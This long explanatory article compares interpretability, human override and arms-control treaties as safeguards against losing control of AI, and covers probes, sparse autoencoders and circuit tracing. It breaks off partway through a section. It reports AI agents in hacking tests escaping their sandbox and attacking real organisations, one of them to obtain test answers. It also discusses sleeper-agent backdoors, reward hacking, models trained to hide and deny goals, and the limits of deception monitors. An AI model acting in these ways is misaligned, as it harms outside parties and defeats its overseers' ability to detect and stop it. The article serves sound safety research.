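# Safeguards against losing control of AI: interpretability, human override and arms-control-style treaties compared

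## What losing control of AI means, and where each safeguard would act

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's effective control, with no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. It has become more pressing as companies have built AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

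Three proposals for preventing loss of control over AI differ mainly in when they would take effect. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Human override is any way for people to stop, pause or reverse what an AI system is doing. The third is an international treaty, modelled on nuclear arms control, that would limit which systems anyone may build.

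### Definitions and degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens its user does not meet this definition if its operator can still retrain it or turn it off. The definition also covers only what the report terms active loss of control, where the system itself undermines oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting. The three safeguards mostly address the active kind.

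Other bodies define loss of control less strictly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 describes it similarly, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Neither definition requires the loss to last, so a system that escaped control for four days before somebody stopped it could meet both and still fall well short of the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the stricter condition that there is no clear path to regaining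 control, but allows for a wide range of causes. The loss could involve one system or many, and could begin with an accident or with a person releasing a highly autonomous system on purpose.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, tried to get round the disagreement by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They then placed each on two axes: severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

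- Deviation: events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark out national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control: events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction.

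The scheme is more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both axes, drew the axes on arbitrary scales, and acknowledge that the boundaries are inexact. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that humanity might lose control irreversibly yet survive in a permanently marginal position. The scheme has no category for this outcome, which is too permanent for the Bounded category and falls short of the extinction that defines the Strict one. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

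Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some find even extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what its operators permit it to do. Since all three conditions are necessary, a safeguard that reliably removed any one of them would be enough to prevent loss of control.

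### How a model acquires goals that nobody wrote

The propensity condition puzzles newcomers most. If a company builds a system, why would the system have aims that the company did not choose?

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Training sets the values of the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers give the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compare its prediction with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, they refine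 the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the patterns behind outputs that score well.

Inference means running the finished model. The program combines a user's request with the weights to produce an answer. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes it fairly conspicuous. But the weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model, so it is much harder to recall once it has spread.

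The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every weight and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed, though the two are easily confused. Training FLOP is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used.

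No one writes down the model's goals at any point in this process. "Goal" here means a consistent pattern in what a system does, and implies nothing about consciousness. A programmer who writes ordinary software can point to the line that makes it do something, but the developer of an AI model chooses the examples and the scoring, and whatever behaviour scores well ends up spread across the weights. When a model's goals conflict with what developers or users intended, researchers call the model misaligned.

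Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The score may be a poor proxy for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The model may also learn the wrong lesson from a good score. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

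The coin agent was competent at getting to the wrong place, which is how misalignment differs from ordinary error. According to the UN panel's September 2026 brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, greater competence corrects mistakes that come from ignorance or confusion, but it can strengthen the unwanted behaviour of a misaligned system.

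### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of control-undermining behaviour, in particular laboratory settings, and that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By the end of that summer, the first claim no longer held.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had left their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. Scientific American reported that the intrusion reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

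A week later the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its own test records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In October it published an analysis of the British case, in which its Mythos 5 model had taken most of the unsanctioned actions. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the case was replayed from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83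 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Whether these incidents count as loss of control depends on the definition. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers saw the Hugging Face breach as the first real-world case of loss of control. That view is defensible under the UN panel's wording, at least for as long as the activity lasted. Under the stricter definition, neither incident qualifies. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model. The British institute halted its test within about an hour of noticing, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. On Apollo Research's scale, the known damage in both cases amounts to Deviation.

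The incidents show that the three conditions can occur together outside a laboratory. Yoshua Bengio made this point for the UN panel, which he co-chairs (he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies are not fully independent). The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that no human directed the individual steps. The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might come, but warned that stopping this episode is no assurance about more capable agents. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, went further and told Fortune (2026) that society does not yet know how to build such agents fully safely.

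There are decent reasons to read less into these incidents. They happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safety measures switched off, and the British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the danger lay more in the freedom of action people had granted than in the language model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted in AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) that the abilities that make models useful to attackers also help defenders. The agents may also have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise, and the British institute was unsure when they recognised the difference.

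The October follow-up weakens that last excuse but does not rule it out. Kumari reported that in the institute's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, but its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated. The gap between 83 per cent and 13 per cent or less suggests that propensity varies a good deal between models, so developers may be able to change it. The incidents leave persistence largely untested, because in the OpenAI and British cases the activity stopped once people acted to stop it. Whether models would resist being switched off is a question for separate experiments.

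### Where the three safeguards would act

Interpretability is meant to reveal a danger, ideally before a model has done anything. It bears on propensity. A developer who could read a model's aims from its internal computations might have learned in advance that this one would go to extreme lengths to cheat on a test. This safeguard works only if the reading is accurate, even for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and if somebody acts on the result.

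Override acts at inference, while the system is running, by removing its opportunity to do harm. The July case shows that being able to stop a system does little on its own. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call could have stopped the evaluation that day but decided that they did not need to. Override works only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act, and if the system is still within reach and does not prevent the shutdown. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) says the Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend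 or shut them down. Such a law would preserve the means to stop a system, but the staff on call would still have to judge when to use it.

A treaty would act earliest, before training, by keeping dangerous systems from being built. It would limit capability, so it would most naturally apply to frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. It would depend on the states that could train such models joining and being able to verify one another's compliance. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for an international institution able to set standards and enable verification. A treaty would also have to set the right limit early enough, because restricting new training runs does nothing about weights that already exist.

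## How interpretability reads a model's internals

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, which makes a model much easier to inspect than a brain. But the record is a vast quantity of unlabelled numbers, and most interpretability research is an attempt to work out what they stand for.

### Activations and superposition

Researchers call these numbers activations. Unlike the weights, they differ for every input. Most of the models that researchers study are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of text and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

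h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Here h is the list. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part processes the information at each token separately. Because layers only add to the list, researchers can split it into contributions from each component, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

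A list of numbers is also a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Most of the methods below assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

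Many neurons (units in an MLP) don't stand for a single concept, although early researchers had hoped that each one would. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three or four if they may overlap. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since measuring one concept also picks up a little of the others, but this does limited damage if only a few concepts are present at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very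 small artificial networks but left open how much would carry over to real ones.

Superposition makes activations harder to read. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a single linear map that recovers every combination of concepts needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of concepts in the combination. A method that searches for the few concepts present needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. Both results assume that researchers already know the directions that represent the concepts, but in a trained network they have to estimate them.

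Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has room to give each concept its own neuron. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, has argued that much of the apparent mixing of meanings comes from bad tools. He reinterpreted the fox-and-car neuron as a detector of pointy objects. In 2023 he managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Frontier models have millions of neurons, and nobody knows yet whether his approach will scale to them.

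### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Probes are among the older tools in the field; researchers popularised them in the second half of the 2010s, mostly to find out whether language models represented grammar. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a direction w and an offset b. The probe then scores any new activation h:

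score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A score above zero means that the probe has detected the property.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only three numbers. They average (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) over a set of deceptive answers and (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) over a set of honest ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction w = (0.6, 0, 0.3). Before the offset, the deceptive average scores 0.60 and the honest average 0.15, so a sensible offset is minus the midpoint, −0.375. A new answer produces the activation (0.7, 0.9, 0.3). Its score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.09 − 0.375 = 0.135, which is above zero, so the probe flags it. The second number, 0.9, is well above both averages and may reflect something unusual in the answer, but it has no effect on the score because the two sets of examples did not differ there.

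Real probes can be almost this simple. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built one from a difference of averages to examine a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger. The probe's training examples were little more than a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". None contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, as Barez and colleagues recount.

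A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. If the classifier is complicated enough, the probe's success may not even show that the information is present, because the classifier might be computing the property itself. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 90 per cent on real labels and 85 per cent on random ones reveals very little.

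A probe's failure to find a property is just as hard to interpret, because the property may be represented at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Probes also need labelled examples, which are hard to get for a property like deception because someone has to know independently when the model was deceiving.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to name the property they are looking for in advance. The autoencoder takes in activations, produces a set of directions called features, and measures how strongly each one is present in a given activation. Researchers had scaled the method to models with billions of weights by mid-2024, and for a while it was the field's main hope.

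The autoencoder is a small separate network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, often four to sixteen times as long, in which nearly all entries should be zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to minimise this loss:

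loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activation perfectly using hundreds of features at once, and researchers would learn nothing from it.

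For example, suppose an activation is h = (1, 1) and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions, each at strength 1, reconstruct h exactly with a penalty of 2λ. The diagonal alone, at strength 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours the one-feature explanation over the two-feature one. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, as superposition would require.

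The output is still only numbers. To name a feature, a person or another AI model reads the passages of text that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. It is easy to read too much into these passages. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature labeled "God" that might also activate on vaguely religious text, on anything awe-inspiring, or on passages with no logical connection to religion.

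Autoencoders also have deeper problems, mostly because the loss doesn't measure meaning. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may never activate. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that are plainly present, although newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

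Feature absorption is probably the most worrying fault for a safeguard. A general feature such as "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" includes part of its direction. A general feature for deception could similarly miss particular kinds of deception, and someone monitoring only that feature would not notice them. An autoencoder's dictionary is one workable way to divide up the activations, and others may fit equally well.

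### Testing what causes what

Probes and autoencoders both find correlations. For example, a model's activations might encode the fact that a user is a nurse without that fact affecting its answer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation partway through the computation, replacing h with h + αv, and then let the computation continue. If v is the direction for some concept and the model uses it, the output should shift accordingly. Researchers can also remove a direction. In the three-number example, removing the component along w from the activation (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) leaves (0.02, 0.9, −0.04), whose score before the offset is zero. If the model's answer then changes, the model was probably using the removed information. A related technique, activation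 patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

Adding a feature tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Models often have several routes to the same answer, so an unchanged output after a removal does not prove that the model was not using the information. Strong steering can also break the model. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Predicting a specific new output beforehand is a better check, because a broken model is unlikely to produce that output by chance.

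### Circuit tracing

Features on their own show what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how it gets from one step to the next. Circuit tracing tries to recover those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

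The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place, whereas this transcoder takes the MLP's input at each layer and predicts the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. It used 30 million features in total. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives what the researchers call a replacement model, which does roughly the same computation through features that people can often interpret.

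The replacement doesn't match the original model exactly, so for each prompt they copied the original's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up the remaining difference. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one. This produced an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mostly features and the connections are influences. They pruned the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

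For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". It also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

A graph of the replacement model is a hypothesis about the real one, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. Finally, they identified the California features in a similar prompt about Oakland and replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with them. The model then answered "Sacramento".

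The swap is very good evidence that the Texas step is real, because it produced the specific answer predicted, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce that answer.

The method has considerable limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were the successes. Error nodes have no interpretation. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why the model attended to one word over another. Without the prompt-by-prompt corrections, the replacement model can differ greatly from the original. Barez and colleagues report that, in an 18-layer test model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of prompts.

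Transcoders may also misrepresent the steps a model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a toy network whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged them to do so. This flaw hides intermediate steps, so it doesn't undermine the Texas finding, where Lindsey and colleagues found one. But the shortcut in the same graph might be partly an artefact. More generally, a graph that shows no hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than one that shows some.

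### Newer methods that produce words

A trained researcher needs an hour or two to broadly understand an attribution graph, and longer to validate that understanding. Several methods from the past year are meant to shorten this process by translating activations directly into language.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt, where words would normally go, and adds a question in plain English. This is convenient, but the oracle is trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, and may not generalise to the questions they care about. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that had undergone further training. An oracle may be unable to describe a concept that is present in the activations,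 so a negative answer doesn't prove that the concept is absent.

Training a natural language autoencoder does not require known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As in a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the reconstruction error, but the activation is encoded as English text instead of feature strengths. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

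The information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code developed by the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction.

But the descriptions often get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description included a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes or recurred over neighbouring tokens. Readers can check claims about the input against the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's own reasoning.

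Steering can indirectly test such claims. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations, rebuilt the activations and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and comparable random steering had less effect. Since the edit altered only the claim about rewards, it seems to have affected something that the model's choice depended on. The technique is still unreliable, and a similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem worked about half the time.

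A third method, the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the words the model produces, immediately or later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and pass the product through the model's ordinary output stage, which gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

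The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports a successful replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. It helps identify what a model is keeping track of, but generally reveals little about how the model worked it out.

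That assessment probably fits all three methods. The ones that write explanations warrant particular caution because a fluent model can guess a good deal from context. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 result that standard benchmarks for such explainers can be solved without access to the target model's internals.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Agents now do part of the research too. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system in which an agent proposes several competing explanations for a feature, writes prompts to tell them apart, and revises the explanations based on the results. A second loop looks for uncatalogued features. The repeated testing produced better explanations than the usual approach of asking a model once for a label.

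An interpretability agent's explanations are hard to grade. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that apparent agreement with explanations human experts had written earlier concealed deeper problems. It proposes testing instead whether components that supposedly do the same job can replace each other inside the model. Using such an agent as a safeguard adds another difficulty, because an agent built on the model under investigation might share its flaws.

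### Whole-model understanding and narrow detection

The most ambitious researchers want to understand everything a model does. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, even if most neurons had clear meanings. His example in the Hindustan Times article is a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a representation of socks.

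To hold back a dangerous model, a developer needs a reliable way to detect the danger but does not need to understand unrelated abilities, such as how the model writes poetry. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probe on these grounds, arguing that a safety filter has to flag the danger even if the mechanism is only explained later.

Causal evidence still matters for detection. A detector that relies on a correlate of deception works only as long as the correlation lasts, and further training or an unfamiliar situation could break it. Evidence that the detected feature causes the behaviour is one of the better reasons to expect the detector to keep working. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probes.

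It is harder to draw conclusions when a detector finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that failing to find problems with their methods would be only very modest evidence against a model being dangerous, because they could easily have missed the relevant computation. Finding a problem can therefore justify delaying a release or shutting a system down, but a negative result doesn't justify much on its own. Certifying a model as safe by examining its internals would require understanding nearly the whole model, which none of these methods makes possible.

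## What interpretability has found, and what it has missed

To measure how often an inspection misses a problem, researchers need models whose problems they already know. Such models rarely occur naturally, so much of the evidence comes from models in which someone planted a flaw for others to find.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden flaw into a model and another group investigates without knowing what the flaw is. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring) and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an exercise of this kind at his company in *The Urgency of Interpretability*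 (April 2025), and wrote that some of the successful teams had made productive use of interpretability tools.

Four teams are too few to give a detection rate, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They chose 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and made four models with each by combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

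With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent without needing access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

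The tools succeeded in individual cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. With a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to regulation and criticism of government, the agent noticed the bias in 8 runs. But it did better with an activation oracle (14 runs) and with two of the text-based tools (15 runs each).

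Some of the failures came from the agent rather than its tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. Text-based methods have also failed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which access to a model's text was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

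In other ways the benchmark is lenient. The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model had a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a harmless model. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, adds that nobody knows whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to those that arise naturally.

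### Probes for deception

Probing is much easier than auditing because a probe's builders have already specified what to look for, and probing gets better results.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published linear probes designed to detect strategic deception. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* said the probes were 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models, but that they might do so on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

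Lowering a probe's threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest behaviour. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, so describing a probe's performance requires both the share of deceptive cases it catches and the share of honest cases it wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise the trade-off over all thresholds as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

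The summary can flatter a probe badly. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs. At 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. (The probe was at some disadvantage, since it read the activations of one model while that model processed transcripts from another.)

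The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to believe was false, and trained several kinds of probe on them. They then applied the probes to agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden second task. After each step the agent took, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

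At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe beat every text-based monitor tested. On the largest Qwen model, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, and it cost far less to run. Its performance was still improving with more training data when all the available data had been used.

The text-based monitors were at a considerable disadvantage because they could not read the agent's written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out because they expect that reasoning to become less informative in future models. Their expectation is reasonable, given that the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. But developers typically use monitors that read both actions and reasoning, and the experiment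 doesn't show that probes outperform those monitors.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried the probes on eight models with hidden goals, each trained to deny its goal. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so the text alone could not show whether a model was lying. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On the worst it was 0.63, and further investigation suggested that this model might not have believed it had the goal. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the admission and the denial as its next words. This simpler method, which does not read the model's internals, did about as well as the probe across the eight models.

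### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. A company applies it to a million actions by its agents, of which 100 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms is real. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad actions, about 99 per cent would be real, so a laboratory result is little help in predicting how well the probe will work in use unless one also knows how rare bad actions are. For half of the alarms in use to be real, the probe could flag only about one in 10,500 good actions by mistake.

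The obvious remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones would remain, few enough for a small team to handle. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because a harmless but odd action, such as a security engineer's agent testing a password system, could easily set off both.

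An attack that takes many steps gives the probe many chances to detect it, but a long honest task also gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest task of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of setting off at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran into this problem, and had to ask the agents specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down. They list false positives among the main obstacles to using probes in practice.

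Such a probe is still useful. It narrows a million actions to about 10,000 while keeping nearly all of the bad ones, and an AI monitor that uses more compute could then read those 10,000. But the probe should not be allowed to shut systems down by itself, because almost every shutdown would be a mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would let them detect a danger without labelled examples of it. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features were good enough for the practical task of recognising that a user wants to do harm, even when the request is disguised.

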